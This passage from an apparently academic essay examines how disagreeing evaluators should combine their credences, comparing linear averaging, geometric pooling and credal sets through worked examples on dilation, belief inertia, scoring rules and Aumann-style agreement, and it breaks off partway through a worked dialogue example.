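### The geometric mean

Geometric pooling can preserve independence. It uses the geometric mean, which for two numbers is the square root of their product. If the meteorologists took this mean for each claim separately, they would get about 0.35 for heads and 0.57 for tails, which don't add up to 1. They should instead take it for each of the four joint outcomes and then divide each result by the total, 0.9017.

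| Outcome | Geometric mean | Divided by the total |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, rain | √(0.08 × 0.33) = 0.1625 | 0.1802 |
| Heads, no rain | √(0.12 × 0.27) = 0.1800 | 0.1996 |
| Tails, rain | √(0.32 × 0.22) = 0.2653 | 0.2942 |
| Tails, no rain | √(0.48 × 0.18) = 0.2939 | 0.3260 |

Heads now has a probability of 0.3798 and rain has 0.4744. Their product is 0.1802, the same as the joint probability in the first row, so the coin is still irrelevant to the rain. It stays irrelevant because each meteorologist's joint credence is a credence about the coin multiplied by a credence about the weather, and the square root of a product is the product of the square roots.

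Geometric averaging works less well when there are more outcomes. Suppose two evaluators agree that two coins are fair and independent. If both coins land heads, there is a draw for a prize, and one evaluator gives the prize a chance of 0.9 while the other gives it 0.1. Three of the five outcomes don't have two heads, and both evaluators give each of these a probability of 1/4, so their geometric means are also 1/4. For two heads with the prize, the evaluators' probabilities are 0.225 and 0.025, and the geometric mean is 0.075. The mean is the same for two heads without the prize. The five means add up to 0.9, so they must be divided by 0.9 to sum to 1, which makes the probability of two heads 0.15 / 0.9 = 1/6. Each coin now has a 4/9 chance of heads, so the coins are no longer fair. They are no longer independent either, because 4/9 × 4/9 is about 0.20, not 1/6. The disagreement about the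 prize has changed the combined probabilities for two coins on which the evaluators agreed. If they had left the prize out of the list of outcomes, the coins would have stayed fair and independent.

In this example, ordinary averaging correctly leaves the probability of two heads at 1/4. It also does better than the geometric mean with the urns. The geometric mean gives all four combinations of colours the same probability, so the peers would learn nothing about the second urn from seeing a red ball drawn from the first. If one evaluator is certain that a claim is true and the other is certain that it is false, both geometric means are zero and the method gives no answer.

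No choice of mean removes the difficulty altogether. Wagner (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Independence Preservation*, finds that when there are at least five possible outcomes, the only way to preserve every independence the peers share, within a large class of reasonable-looking rules, is to adopt all of one expert's opinions. The meteorologists can still preserve the one independence they care about, for instance by averaging their credences in heads and in rain separately and multiplying the results. But they have to decide in advance which independence to preserve, and a rule based only on their credences can't make that choice.

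### The order of averaging and learning

Averaging also doesn't fit well with the standard rule for updating on new evidence. Under that rule, someone who learns e should change their credence in h to their old credence in h and e together, divided by their old credence in e.

In Weber's example, two detectives, Richard and Siena, are investigating a murder. Let h be the claim that the butler did it, and e the claim that the gardener saw the butler in the billiard room just before the crime. Both detectives give a probability of 1/4 to h and e both being true. Richard gives e a probability of 1/2, and Siena gives it 1/3. The gardener then confirms e.

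If they update first, Richard's credence in h becomes (1/4) / (1/2) = 1/2 and Siena's becomes (1/4) / (1/3) = 3/4. The average is 5/8.

If they average first, they have 1/4 for h and e together and 5/12 for e. Updating then gives (1/4) / (5/12) = 3/5.

The two results differ because updating an average changes the weights. Richard thought e more likely than Siena did, by a ratio of 3 to 2, so averaging first gives his conclusion 3/5 of the weight and hers 2/5. The same mechanism made the coin relevant to the rain. The detectives no longer have equal weight, though one could defend the change as a reward for the better prediction. Jehle and Fitelson's numbers produce a larger gap. If both judges learn that the next answer is long, updating first gives a credence of 0.51 that it is correct, and averaging first gives 0.59.

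Weber generally advises taking in new evidence before exchanging views. A disagreement then shows that at least one of the detectives has misjudged the evidence as a whole, including the gardener's statement, and each learns what the other makes of it. He makes an exception for calculations that nobody disputes, because if the peers do these before comparing notes, errors in their starting numbers can grow by different amounts, and averaging afterwards can leave the results incoherent.

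Weber treats the case above as an exception. He prefers 3/5 there because the detectives have already stated their credences in e and in h and e together, so only the arithmetic remains. He thinks real detectives would more likely discuss how probable the butler's guilt is and how strongly the gardener's evidence supports it. Suppose Richard's credence in h is 3/5 and would rise to 4/5 if he learned e, while Siena's is 2/5 and would not change. If they average before interviewing the gardener, both have a credence of 1/2, and when they learn e, Richard sees a reason to change his credence but Siena still does not. If they interview the gardener first, their average is 3/5, which reflects both opinions of the gardener's evidence. Weber recommends exchanging views last in this case.

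The advice is sensible for people who can choose when to talk. It works less well as a defence of averaging, because it makes the right credence depend on which opinions the detectives happened to tell each other.

Wilson (2009), in *Disagreement, Equal Weight and Commutativity*, points out that peers sometimes have no set order in which to average their credences and take in new evidence. In his example, two peers know that a coin is either fair or certain to land heads, and they have credences of 0.8 and 0.2 that it is biased. If they average and then see it land heads, they both end at 0.67. If they see the toss first, their credences become 0.89 and 0.33, which average to 0.61. If they learn of the toss and each other's opinions at the same time, averaging gives no definite answer. Wilson thinks it would be ad hoc to insist on one order without an independent reason. Weber replies that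 he has one, and that peers who learn both at once should take in the evidence and then try to exchange views again.

Averaging opinions one at a time can also make the result depend on their order, even when nobody learns anything new about the question itself. In an example from Gardiner's *The Commutativity of Evidence*, Anna has a credence of 0.5 that the local cinema is showing *The Hobbit* tonight. She meets Beccy, who has 0.1, and moves to 0.3. Then she meets Claire, who has 0.9, and moves to 0.6. If she had met Claire first, she would have moved to 0.7 and then to 0.4. The last person's credence counts for half of the result, and each earlier credence counts for less. Anna can avoid this by remembering all three credences and averaging them at once, which gives 0.5 in either order. A developer who keeps every evaluator's score can do the same.

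Geometric pooling solves Wilson's problem, though not Gardiner's. In Wilson's example, one peer starts with odds of 4 that the coin is biased, and the other with odds of 1/4. Heads is twice as likely if the coin is biased than if it isn't, so seeing heads doubles anyone's odds.

- Pool, then update: √(4 × ¼) = 1, which doubles to 2.
- Update, then pool: √(8 × ½) = 2.

The odds are 2 in both cases, which is a credence of 0.67. The detectives also get the same credence, about 0.63, whether they pool before or after they hear from the gardener. In general, updating on shared evidence removes the outcomes that the evidence rules out and rescales the rest, and geometric pooling gives the same proportions among the remaining outcomes whether it comes before or after the update. Weber's report that switching to a geometric mean doesn't help is true only if the peers take the mean for each claim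 separately.

However, the evidence has to be shared. If only one of Wilson's peers sees the coin land heads, updating and then pooling gives odds of √(4 × ½), or about 1.4, so the toss has less effect than it should. Upco, which multiplies the odds without taking the square root, would give that toss its full effect, but it double-counts shared evidence.

### What the average leaves out

Averaging two meteorologists' forecasts of 0.4 and 0.55 for rain gives 0.475, which looks more exact than either forecast, even though the meteorologists interpreted the same data quite differently. The third decimal place reflects no knowledge about the weather. A more serious problem is that the average often can't replace the original forecasts, as Wilson's coin shows. Each pair of peers below has an average credence of 0.5 that the coin is biased, and then sees it land heads.

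| Credences before the toss | Average before | Average after both update |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.66 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.61 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.56 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.51 |

A reader who knew only the average would update 0.5 to 0.67 in every case. That is close to the average the first pair would give if asked again after the toss, but far from the last pair's, because each peer in that pair was already so sure that one toss hardly moved them.

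The average also doesn't show how many verdicts went into it. If a new evaluator reports 0.9, an earlier average of 0.5 should rise to 0.63 if it came from two evaluators, but only to 0.54 if it came from nine. Averaged credences for heads and for rain don't show whether the meteorologists thought the two were connected, so a reader can't work out the probability of both from the averages alone.

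Baird (1985), in *Lehrer/wagner consensual probabilities do not adequately summarize the available information*, objected on these general grounds to the weighted averages that Lehrer and Wagner recommend. The accuracy argument for averaging still holds for a developer who has to report a single number. But the developer should also store the separate scores, because they can't be recovered from the average.

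## What does it mean to suspend judgment across an interval?

A credal set, the usual representation of suspended judgment across an interval, can describe one person's opinion even when nobody disagrees. In an example from *Vague Credence* (Lyon, 2015), an urn holds 100 balls, of which 30 are black and the other 70 are red or blue in an unknown proportion. Your credence that a randomly drawn ball is black should be 0.3. For your credence that it is blue, the evidence excludes values above 0.7 but doesn't favour any value below that. Some philosophers think you may choose any value from 0 to 0.7, and others think your opinion should include all of them.

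On the second view, a set of probability functions represents your opinion. Each function gives a probability to every claim under consideration, so each is a complete opinion of the kind that someone with precise credences has. The lower probability of a claim is the smallest value that any function in the set gives it, and the upper probability is the largest. For blue these are 0 and 0.7, and for black they are both 0.3. Either one determines the other:

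lower probability of E = 1 − upper probability of not-E

The set contains more information than the ranges. Red also has a range from 0 to 0.7, and you couldn't work out the probability of "red or blue" from the two ranges alone. But every function in the set gives "red or blue" a probability of exactly 0.7, because the functions that give more to blue give less to red.

For A and B, the simplest credal set has two members, A's probability function and B's. The lower probability that the answer is correct is 1/4 and the upper probability is 3/4. Given new evidence, we update each function by the usual rule. If two evaluators agree about everything, the set has one member and the model reduces to ordinary probability.

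### Levi and the neutral starting point

Keynes argued in 1921 that some probabilities can't be compared with each other, and the statistician I. J. Good later held that most subjective probabilities belong only to an interval. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix* describes these views as forerunners of the theory that the philosopher Isaac Levi developed from 1974 onwards. Levi distinguished two reasons for not stating a precise credence. One is that you have one but can't say what it is, perhaps because introspection is unreliable. The other, which is the only one that involves suspending judgment, is that you understand your evidence perfectly well and conclude that any precise number would be "unwarranted and arbitrary".

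Levi also applied this idea to disagreement. Stewart and Ojea Quintana, in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling with Imprecise Probabilities*, explain his distinction between consensus at the end of an inquiry and the consensus needed to begin one. If one person believes a claim and another disbelieves it, they can begin by both suspending judgment, so that neither assumes what they are trying to find out. Levi thought that compromising on a precise credence could not provide such a neutral starting point. A and B both rejected 1/2 before they met and have found no evidence for it since, so he would compare their adopting it to a vote or a bargain. For Levi, suspending judgment between 1/4 and 3/4 means treating both as permissible for reasoning and making decisions until an inquiry gives a reason to exclude one.

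This is a good argument for people who are about to investigate something together, but it is weaker when nobody will investigate further. A patient who has to choose a treatment tonight needs the best available advice, even if it favors one of the two physicians.

### The argument from prices

Elkin and Wheeler argue for credal sets by asking how peers should trade. Someone with a precise credence has a single fair price for a bet, while someone with a credal set has two prices. The lower probability is the most they would pay for the bet, and the upper probability is the least they would sell it for.

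One meteorologist has a credence of 0.40 that it will rain in Riga, and another has 0.55. Both would buy a contract that pays one euro if it rains for less than 40 cents, but only the second would buy it for between 40 and 55 cents. She knows that the first is her peer, so his refusal is a sign that she may be paying too much, and Elkin and Wheeler conclude that she should lower her highest buying price to 40 cents. Similarly, both would sell the contract for more than 55 cents, but only the first would sell it for between 40 and 55 cents. Her refusal is a sign that he may be selling too cheaply, so he should raise his lowest selling price to 55 cents. Both would then buy below 40 cents, sell above 55 cents, and do neither in between.

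This also gives an argument against staying steadfast. Suppose the first meteorologist adopts both prices and the second keeps buying and selling at 55 cents. The second then makes purchases that a peer expects to lose money, while nobody expects the first to lose money on his trades. Elkin and Wheeler think she is accepting a risk that he avoids, though she has no reason to think she is better informed.

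The two prices also distinguish suspending judgment from having a credence of 1/2. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) points out that a small improvement breaks a tie between two equally good options but may not settle a choice between options you can't compare. Someone with a credence of 1/2 that the answer is correct doesn't mind whether they buy the contract at 50 cents, but would buy it at 49. If A and B suspend judgment from 1/4 to 3/4, they won't buy it at 50 cents, 49 or even 30.

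The price argument shows that each meteorologist should respond to the other, but not how far. Averaging would also lower the second meteorologist's buying price, from 55 to 47.5 cents. The price falls to 40 only if we assume that one peer's doubt about a trade is enough to stop the other from making it. That policy is cautious, but if 0.55 was the right credence, a meteorologist who refuses to pay 45 cents gives up an expected gain of 10 cents. Elkin and Wheeler don't explain why avoiding bad trades should matter so much more than making good ones.

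### Was either evaluator entitled to a number?

Weber argues that a disagreement can show that both people were already making a mistake before they talked. Suppose a history professor remembers that Julius Caesar died in 42 BC and then reads in an encyclopedia that it was 44 BC. He should change his mind, but he was reasonable to trust his memory until then. Now suppose he studies the evidence and concludes that Caesar would have ruined the Roman Empire if he had lived another ten or twenty years, while a colleague concludes the opposite from the same evidence. Weber thinks both historians learn from this disagreement that the evidence was never conclusive enough for what they believed.

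Weber sees no reason why discovering the disagreement should make a precise credence rational if neither historian was entitled to one before. They should instead spread the difference and stay agnostic about which value in the range their evidence supports.

The inference from "at least one of us has misread the evidence" to "neither of us was entitled to a precise credence" is doubtful. It is plausible for the historians, because the evidence about what Caesar would have done is thin and a competent person could read it either way. But evaluators also disagree when the evidence is good and one of them slips. A slip by B is no reason to think that A overestimated the evidence. If A can't tell who slipped, A has a reason to become less confident now, but not to think that the earlier credence was a mistake.

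Weber misreads Elkin and Wheeler when he says that his view differs from theirs because they allow peers to adopt any of the credences in the disagreement. Elkin and Wheeler write that their account prescribes "a unique set-based credal judgment" for all parties, and they use the price argument against a meteorologist who keeps her original credence. The misreading may come from their Reasonable Range Principle, which any credence within the peers' range satisfies, but they offer that principle as a minimum requirement. On both accounts, A and B should give up their precise credences, but the accounts differ in their reasons and in how they treat the values between 1/4 and 3/4.

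### Two values or everything between them?

A set of probability functions is convex if it contains every weighted average of its members. Levi required credal sets to be convex, so A and B would have to include every value from 1/4 to 3/4. Weber usually includes the values in between too, "for plausibility's sake". Elkin and Wheeler allow people to include them but don't require it.

Levi filled in the interval because weighted averages look like possible resolutions of the conflict, and people who suspend judgment shouldn't rule these out in advance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy criticizes him for not clearly explaining why averages, and only averages, should count as possible resolutions. His idea of a neutral starting point also seems to count against him, because A and B agreed in rejecting 1/2.

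Filling in the set also brings back the problem of lost independence. The two meteorologists agree that a coin toss is irrelevant to the rain, so both members of the unfilled set treat the two events as independent. Now take a weighted average that gives the second meteorologist weight w and the first 1 − w. Its probability for heads and rain together exceeds the product of its separate probabilities by

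w(1 − w) × (difference in heads) × (difference in rain)

With differences of 0.4 and 0.15, this is 0.06 × w(1 − w), which is zero only when w is 0 or 1. Those two cases correspond to the original meteorologists. Every function we add between them makes the coin relevant to the weather.

The range for rain, however, is still 0.40 to 0.55 after heads, as it was before the toss. The function halfway between the meteorologists moves from 0.475 to about 0.51, but another function moves from about 0.44 to 0.475 and takes its place. Someone who looks only at the range would think the coin didn't matter, even though almost every function in the set has changed.

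Elkin and Wheeler give another example of how much a range can leave out. They add two meteorologists who think the coin toss is relevant to whether it rains. One has a credence of 0.40 in rain, which would rise to 0.55 after heads, and the other has a credence of 0.55, which would fall to 0.40. The group's ranges for heads, for rain, for both together, and for rain after heads stay the same, although half of the group now rejects the original pair's view that the coin and the rain are independent.

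We can include intermediate values without losing independence by filling in the range for each claim separately. The resulting set isn't convex. It contains every combination of a credence in heads from 0.2 to 0.6 with a credence in rain from 0.40 to 0.55, and each function treats the two as independent. Weber calculates in a similar way when two claims are independent, and the result can be much wider than the range of the peers' own opinions. Suppose one judge gives probabilities of 1/4 and 3/4 to two independent claims, and the other gives 3/4 and 1/4. Each gives both claims together a probability of 3/16, so they seem to agree. But if either judge could be right about either claim, the probability that both claims are true ranges from 1/16 to 9/16. Weber prefers this wider range because the narrower one leaves out possibilities that the judges should take seriously.

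For a sum that anyone can check, such as the restaurant bill, it is a mistake to include the values between 0 and 1 even for a single claim, because none of them can be right. Weber would represent the friends' opinion about $43 by the set {0, 1}. This set has the same lower and upper probabilities as the full interval from 0 to 1, so only the set itself shows that the friends are undecided between two definite answers.

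This describes what the bill supports, but it is a poor guide to how much the friends should trust each other. If a third friend does the sum and also gets $43, the first two should become more confident of that amount. They can't if their credences are 0 and 1, because updating never changes those values. The friends would do better to give $43 and $45 roughly equal credences, as Christensen suggests, and then raise one of them when the third friend gives a total.

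### What sets preserve when opinions are combined

Stewart and Ojea Quintana ask which of the usual requirements for combining opinions a rule can satisfy if it may return a set. They prove most of their results for the filled-in set, then state that the unfilled set, which contains only the evaluators' own functions, does at least as well on these requirements.

| Requirement | Average | Geometric mean | Filled-in set | Unfilled set |
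|---|---|---|---|---|
| The result for a claim depends only on the credences in that claim | yes | not always | yes | yes |
| Listing outcomes in more detail makes no difference | yes | not always | yes | yes |
| Shared evidence has the same effect before or after combining | not always | yes | yes | yes |
| If everyone thinks one event irrelevant to another, learning it leaves the result unchanged | not always | not always | yes | yes |
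| Events that everyone thinks independent are independent in every function | not always | not always | not always | yes |

The third row shows why a set avoids the detectives' problem with the order of averaging and learning. Learning changes the weights in an average, but the filled-in set already contains the averages with all possible weights, so changing the weights doesn't affect the set. The detectives end up with a range from 1/2 to 3/4 for the butler's guilt whether they combine their opinions before or after hearing from the gardener.

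Weber finds that the order can still matter for his version, because he forms a range for each claim and then calculates with the ranges. Suppose Richard gives the gardener's evidence a probability of 1/2 and gives the evidence and the butler's guilt together 1/4, while Siena gives them 3/4 and 3/8. Both would have a credence of 1/2 in the butler's guilt after hearing the evidence. But if they first turn their credences into ranges, then divide the range for the evidence and guilt together by the range for the evidence, they get a range from 1/3 to 3/4 for the butler's guilt. They can avoid this by keeping each detective's full probability function instead of a separate range for each claim.

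One requirement on Stewart and Ojea Quintana's list is that evidence known to only one person should have the same effect as evidence known to the whole group. The filled-in set fails it, and they think a set should, because private information isn't common ground. That seems right for people looking for a neutral starting point, but a developer who wants the most accurate score would prefer to use everything either evaluator knows.

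These results are also less surprising than they look, at least for the unfilled set, which just lists the original opinions. Anything true of each opinion is therefore true of everything in the set. Stewart and Ojea Quintana accept that in a sense this is declining to aggregate, but they ask why anyone should insist on a precise average. One reason is the accuracy argument, which applies to people who have to report a number.

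### More evaluators never narrow the range

Suppose nine evaluators have a credence of 0.6 and one has 0.1. Their average is 0.55, but the range runs from 0.1 to 0.6, just as it would with one evaluator on each side. Adding another evaluator can widen the range or leave it unchanged, but never narrow it. The decision theorist Robert Nau objected to a similar method for this reason. He thought collecting more opinions should at least sometimes make a group's opinion more precise.

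Stewart and Ojea Quintana reply that the objection rests on a misunderstanding of what the set is for. The set represents people's common ground, and larger groups are likely to have less in common, so it should grow as people are added. It can narrow when people learn about the world, but it shouldn't narrow just because more opinions have been collected.

If the lone outlier joined the majority, as Elkin and Wheeler think may be reasonable, only 0.6 would remain. This is sensible, but it requires the peers to judge, before they form the set, that the outlier has probably made a mistake. Under the price argument alone, all ten would refuse to pay more than 10 cents for a bet that nine of them valued at 60 cents.

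The difficulty is worse when evaluators make independent random errors. Suppose the evidence supports a credence of 0.5 and each evaluator's credence is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.3 and 0.7.

| Evaluators | Expected width of the range | Typical error of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 0.39 | 0.01 |

With 100 evaluators, the average has a very small typical error (standard deviation), and the range is about three times as wide as with two. Stewart and Ojea Quintana's reply therefore defends the set well as a record of what people still dispute, but using the set's width to measure how uncertain one should be about the answer would be a mistake.

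### When learning widens the range

Learning usually narrows a range, but can also widen it. Sometimes you know in advance that the range will widen no matter what you learn, which is called dilation. In a 1993 paper, Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman investigated when this happens, and the philosopher Roger White later used a coin example to turn it into an objection to credal sets.

We can adapt White's example to A and B, who have suspended judgment across the interval from 1/4 to 3/4 on whether an answer is correct. Someone who knows the truth paints over both sides of a fair coin, then writes "correct" on one side and "incorrect" on the other, with the true label on the heads side. A and B can see the labels but can't tell which side is heads. Before the toss, their credence in heads is exactly 1/2.

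The coin lands with "correct" facing up. It has therefore landed heads if the answer is correct and tails if it isn't. For a function in the set that gives the answer a probability q of being correct, the new probability of heads is

(q × ½) / (q × ½ + (1 − q) × ½) = q

The probability of heads ranges from 1/4 to 3/4, as q does. If "incorrect" had landed face up, the probability of heads would have been 1 − q, which covers the same range. So A and B know before they look that looking will replace a precise credence of 1/2 with a range from 1/4 to 3/4. Whichever label they see, the most they would pay for a one-euro bet on heads falls from 50 cents to 25.

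This can't happen to someone with a precise credence. If they are 0.85 confident that the answer is correct, their credence in heads becomes 0.85 after one label and 0.15 after the other. The labels are equally likely, so the two credences average to the original 1/2.

Dilation is easier to understand if we think of the set as two people. If A and B had never suspended judgment, then after seeing "correct", A would have a credence of 1/4 in heads and B would have 3/4. They agreed about the coin before the toss, but now disagree because the shared observation connected the coin to a question on which they already disagreed. They could not consistently remain undecided about the answer but have a credence of 1/2 in heads, since they now know that heads and a correct answer go together.

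This explains the widening, but A and B might still prefer not to look at the coin before betting on it, which is an odd attitude to free information. Bradley and Steele's *Uncertainty, learning, and the “Problem” of dilation* examines changing the updating rule and excluding credal sets that dilate as two ways to avoid or reduce the problem.

### When a range from 0 to 1 never narrows

A more serious problem arises when the evaluators' scores are far apart. Suppose some new evidence is nine times as likely if the answer is correct as if it isn't, so it multiplies everyone's odds by 9.

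| Range before | Range after |
|---|---|
| 0.25 to 0.75 | 0.75 to 0.96 |
| 0.01 to 0.99 | 0.08 to 0.999 |
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |

The first range moves up and becomes much narrower. The third doesn't move, and stronger evidence wouldn't move it either. Credences of 0 and 1 never change, and even if we leave them out, some credence in the set is always close enough to 0 to remain low after the evidence. Philosophers call this problem belief inertia. Because of it, two evaluators who are certain of opposite verdicts could suspend judgment and then learn nothing from any amount of ordinary evidence.

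In *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, Vallinder discusses belief inertia as a difficulty for the view that a credal set should include every function compatible with the evidence. If you know nothing about a coin's bias, such a set includes some functions that a thousand tosses would hardly affect. Elkin, who defends credal sets as a response to peer disagreement, admits that they have shortcomings for inductive reasoning.

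The usual reply is to leave out the stubborn functions. Suppose each function in the set treats its starting opinion about the coin as if it were worth exactly two earlier tosses. One function counts them as two heads, another as two tails, and others divide them in every way in between, including fractions. Before any real tosses, the credence that the next toss will land heads ranges from 0 to 1. After 7 heads in 10 tosses, it ranges from

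7/12 = 0.58 to 9/12 = 0.75

After n tosses the range is 2/(n + 2) wide, so it narrows as the evidence grows. Lyon describes the same pattern for a coin of unknown bias, under what he calls plausible real-life assumptions. Bradley (2022) claims in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist* that belief inertia isn't a problem for a large class of credal sets.

The reply works, but it gives up some of the original motivation for suspending judgment. Your evidence about the coin gave you no reason to give your starting opinion as much weight as two tosses rather than two hundred. The reply also doesn't help with two evaluators who are certain of opposite verdicts on a single answer. They would have to treat 0 and 1 as exaggerations and move them inward before new evidence could change the set.

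### How accurate is an interval?

Besides measuring accuracy, the Brier score gives precise forecasters a reason to be honest. If your credence is q and you report x, your expected penalty is

q(1 − x)² + (1 − q)x² = (x − q)² + q(1 − q)

This is smallest when x = q, so you expect to do best by reporting what you think. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper.

It isn't obvious how to score an interval. Suppose A and B report the range from 1/4 to 3/4 and the answer turns out to be correct. If we score the value in the range closest to the truth, the squared-error penalty is 1/16. But then everyone should report the range from 0 to 1, which always gets a perfect score. If we score the value furthest from the truth, the penalty is 9/16, and widening a range can only make the score worse. Everyone should then report a single number, even if they have suspended judgment.

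In *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities* (2012), Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane prove that no single-number score is strictly proper for interval forecasts. They do construct a score with several parts, which ranks forecasts by the first part and uses later parts to break ties, but it depends on a particular rule for making decisions with credal sets.

A developer can therefore compare two averaging methods by their Brier scores over a thousand answers. But to compare an average with an interval, the developer would first have to decide how much to value precision, which accuracy alone doesn't determine.

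### A single credence that is easily moved

Some people who find precise credences misleading still reject intervals as the remedy. They think you should give your best single number and say how easily new evidence would change it. Lewis (2020), in *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, recommends this because a vague estimate throws away information. Instead of rounding 0.37 to "roughly 0.4", you could say 0.37 and add that you would expect an hour's thought to move it up or down by a factor of 2.

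The beta distributions, a family of probability distributions over an unknown rate, show how this works. Suppose you want to know how often a system answers correctly. With the distribution Beta(a, b), your credence that its next answer will be correct is a/(a + b), and each correct answer you see adds 1 to a. Beta(1, 1) and Beta(50, 50) both give 1/2. After one correct answer, they give

2/3 = 0.67 and 51/101 = 0.505

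The first is the opinion of someone with hardly any evidence, and the second is that of someone with a lot of evidence that the rate is close to one half. Both people have precise credences at every stage, so both can learn from evidence and receive a Brier score, and neither is subject to dilation.

You can represent a disagreement in the same way. If one evaluator thinks the system is right a quarter of the time and the other thinks it is right three quarters of the time, you could give each rate a probability of 1/2. Your credence that the next answer will be correct is then 1/2, and one correct answer raises it to 0.625. If both evaluators had been sure that the rate was 1/2, your credence would have stayed at 1/2. Reporting the average with the probabilities of the two rates therefore avoids much of what was wrong with the bare average, which was the same whether or not the evaluators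 agreed.

The method is less helpful for a single answer, such as the one that A and B are judging. Evidence that is three times as likely if the answer is correct as if it is wrong moves every credence of 1/2 to 3/4, however people arrived at the 1/2. People who share that credence differ in how much evidence they expect to find if they keep looking. A and B could still follow Lewis's suggestion and say how far an hour's thought would move them, but that is a separate estimate, which neither has given.

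Defenders of credal sets can also object that resilience only moves the arbitrary choice elsewhere. Beta(1, 1), Beta(2, 2) and an even split between the two evaluators' rates all give 1/2 at first, but after one correct answer they give 0.67, 0.60 and 0.625 respectively. You can't work out which of these to use from the fact that two peers disagree. Levi's complaint about unwarranted numbers applies to this choice as much as to the original 1/2.

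The same complaint applies to intervals, though. Lyon compares credences to clouds, which have no exact edges, and points out that an interval has two. In a disagreement the edges come from the evaluators' verdicts, so they aren't arbitrary in the way freely chosen edges would be, but they are only as trustworthy as A's 1/4 and B's 3/4. Lyon prefers to treat a precise credence and a credal set as two imperfect models of the same vague opinion. He combines them into one model and presents empirical evidence that groups can form more accurate credences this way.

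## What does it show that a disagreement persists?

When A puts the probability that an answer is correct at 1/4 and B puts it at 3/4, one of them may have read the answer carelessly, B may have noticed something A missed, or they may mean different things by "correct". Whether averaging or suspending judgment makes sense depends on the explanation. There are three ways to test a disagreement, and each helps rule out a different explanation.

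| If the disagreement remains after | it is probably not due to |
|---|---|
| both evaluators score the answer again, many times | random variation in their scores |
| they learn each other's scores and can revise their own | private information that a score can convey |
| they share their reasons | evidence or arguments that only one of them had considered |

### Scoring the same thing again

Suppose A gives an essay 5 out of 10 and B gives it 8. A simple model of a score is

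score = true quality + bias + noise

An evaluator's bias is the amount by which they are consistently too generous or too harsh, and noise is the error that changes from one reading to the next. If the noise has a standard deviation of 2 points for both evaluators, the gap between two single scores has a standard deviation of √(2² + 2²), or about 2.8. If the noise also follows a normal distribution, even two evaluators with no bias would differ by 3 points or more about 29% of the time, so a single gap of that size is weak evidence of bias.

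Now suppose each of them reads the essay 16 times, and their averages are still 5 and 8. Each average has a standard error of 2/√16 = 0.5, so the gap between the averages has a standard error of √(0.5² + 0.5²), or about 0.7. The actual gap of 3 is more than four times that. Noise alone would produce a gap this large less than once in 40,000 attempts, so A and B almost certainly have different biases.

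The calculation assumes that the readings are independent, but a person who remembers giving the essay an 8 will tend to give it an 8 again. An AI judge that starts afresh each time doesn't have this problem, and AI judges' scores vary enough to make the test necessary. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had 12 models rate responses to 5,000 prompts, with ten ratings for each response. The most consistent models gave their most frequent score only 70–80% of the time, and the least consistent did so 40–50% of the time. A developer can switch off the random sampling so that a judge always gives the same score, but repeating the test then reveals nothing. Girrbach and colleagues tested an alternative, which was to average the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. This gives roughly the value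 that the average of many runs would approach.

Having an evaluator score again can also reveal that they had no opinion. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's choices between responses, and *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some of these choices reflect no preference. If someone picks each response half the time when asked repeatedly, they may have no preference for an average to recover.

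Repetition doesn't remove bias, however. If b₁ and b₂ are the two evaluators' biases, the average of all 32 scores is

true quality + (b₁ + b₂)/2 + a small remainder of noise

More readings shrink the noise but leave half the sum of the biases in the average.

### Exchanging scores

Suppose A and B now tell each other their credences. A theorem in *Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) describes when they can go on disagreeing. A prior is a person's credence before receiving some information, and a posterior is their credence afterwards. A fact is common knowledge between two people if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that they know it, and so on. Aumann proved that if two people have the same priors, and their posteriors for a claim are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal, even if their information is quite different.

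The proof is by contradiction. Suppose it were common knowledge that A's credence is 1/4 and B's is 3/4. We can group all the situations compatible with what is common knowledge by what A would have learned in each. A's credence is 1/4 in every group, so the claim must have a probability of 1/4 across all the situations together. If we group the same situations by what B would have learned, the probability must be 3/4. But A and B share a prior, which can't give the claim two different probabilities across the same situations.

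Two evaluators can know each other's credences and still disagree. In a card version of Aumann's example, one of four equally likely cards, numbered 1 to 4, lies face down, and the claim is that it is 1 or 4. A learns whether the card is in the lower pair or the upper pair, and B learns only whether it is 4. If the card is 1, A's credence is 1/2 and B's is 1/3, and each can work out the other's. But B can't rule out card 3, and if the card were 3, A wouldn't know whether B's credence was 1/3 or 1. Their credences are therefore not common knowledge.

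The disagreement ends once A and B announce their credences. B announces 1/3, so A learns that the card isn't 4. A still announces 1/2. If the card were 3, A would now know that the claim was false, so B rules out 3 and moves to 1/2 as well.

*We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) showed that this process always ends in agreement if two people have the same priors, each could have received only finitely many different pieces of information, and both revise their credences correctly after every announcement. But it can take any number of rounds, and the two may repeat the same conflicting credences until the last round. *Rational Dialogues* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 2023) gives an example with the same credences as A and B. The version below scales the example's numbers up to whole numbers. It has 3,280 equally likely situations, and each evaluator receives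 one of five private clues about the answer.

| | A has clue 1 | A has clue 2 | A has clue 3 | A has clue 4 | A has clue 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B has clue 1 | 27 correct, 9 incorrect | | | | |
| B has clue 2 | | 27 correct | 9 incorrect | | |
| B has clue 3 | 72 incorrect | 216 correct | | | |
| B has clue 4 | | | 3 correct | | 1 incorrect |
| B has clue 5 | | 729 incorrect | | 2187 correct | |

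Suppose both have clue 1, and B speaks first.

1. B says 3/4. A learns nothing, because B would say this with any clue.
2. A says 1/4. With clue 4 or 5, A would have been certain, so B can rule those out.
3. B says 3/4 again. With clue 4 or 5, B would now have been certain, so A can rule those out.
4. A says 1/4 again, which rules out A's clues 2 and 3 for the same reason.
5. B says 3/4 again. With clue 3, B would now have been certain that the answer was incorrect, so A knows that B has clue 1.
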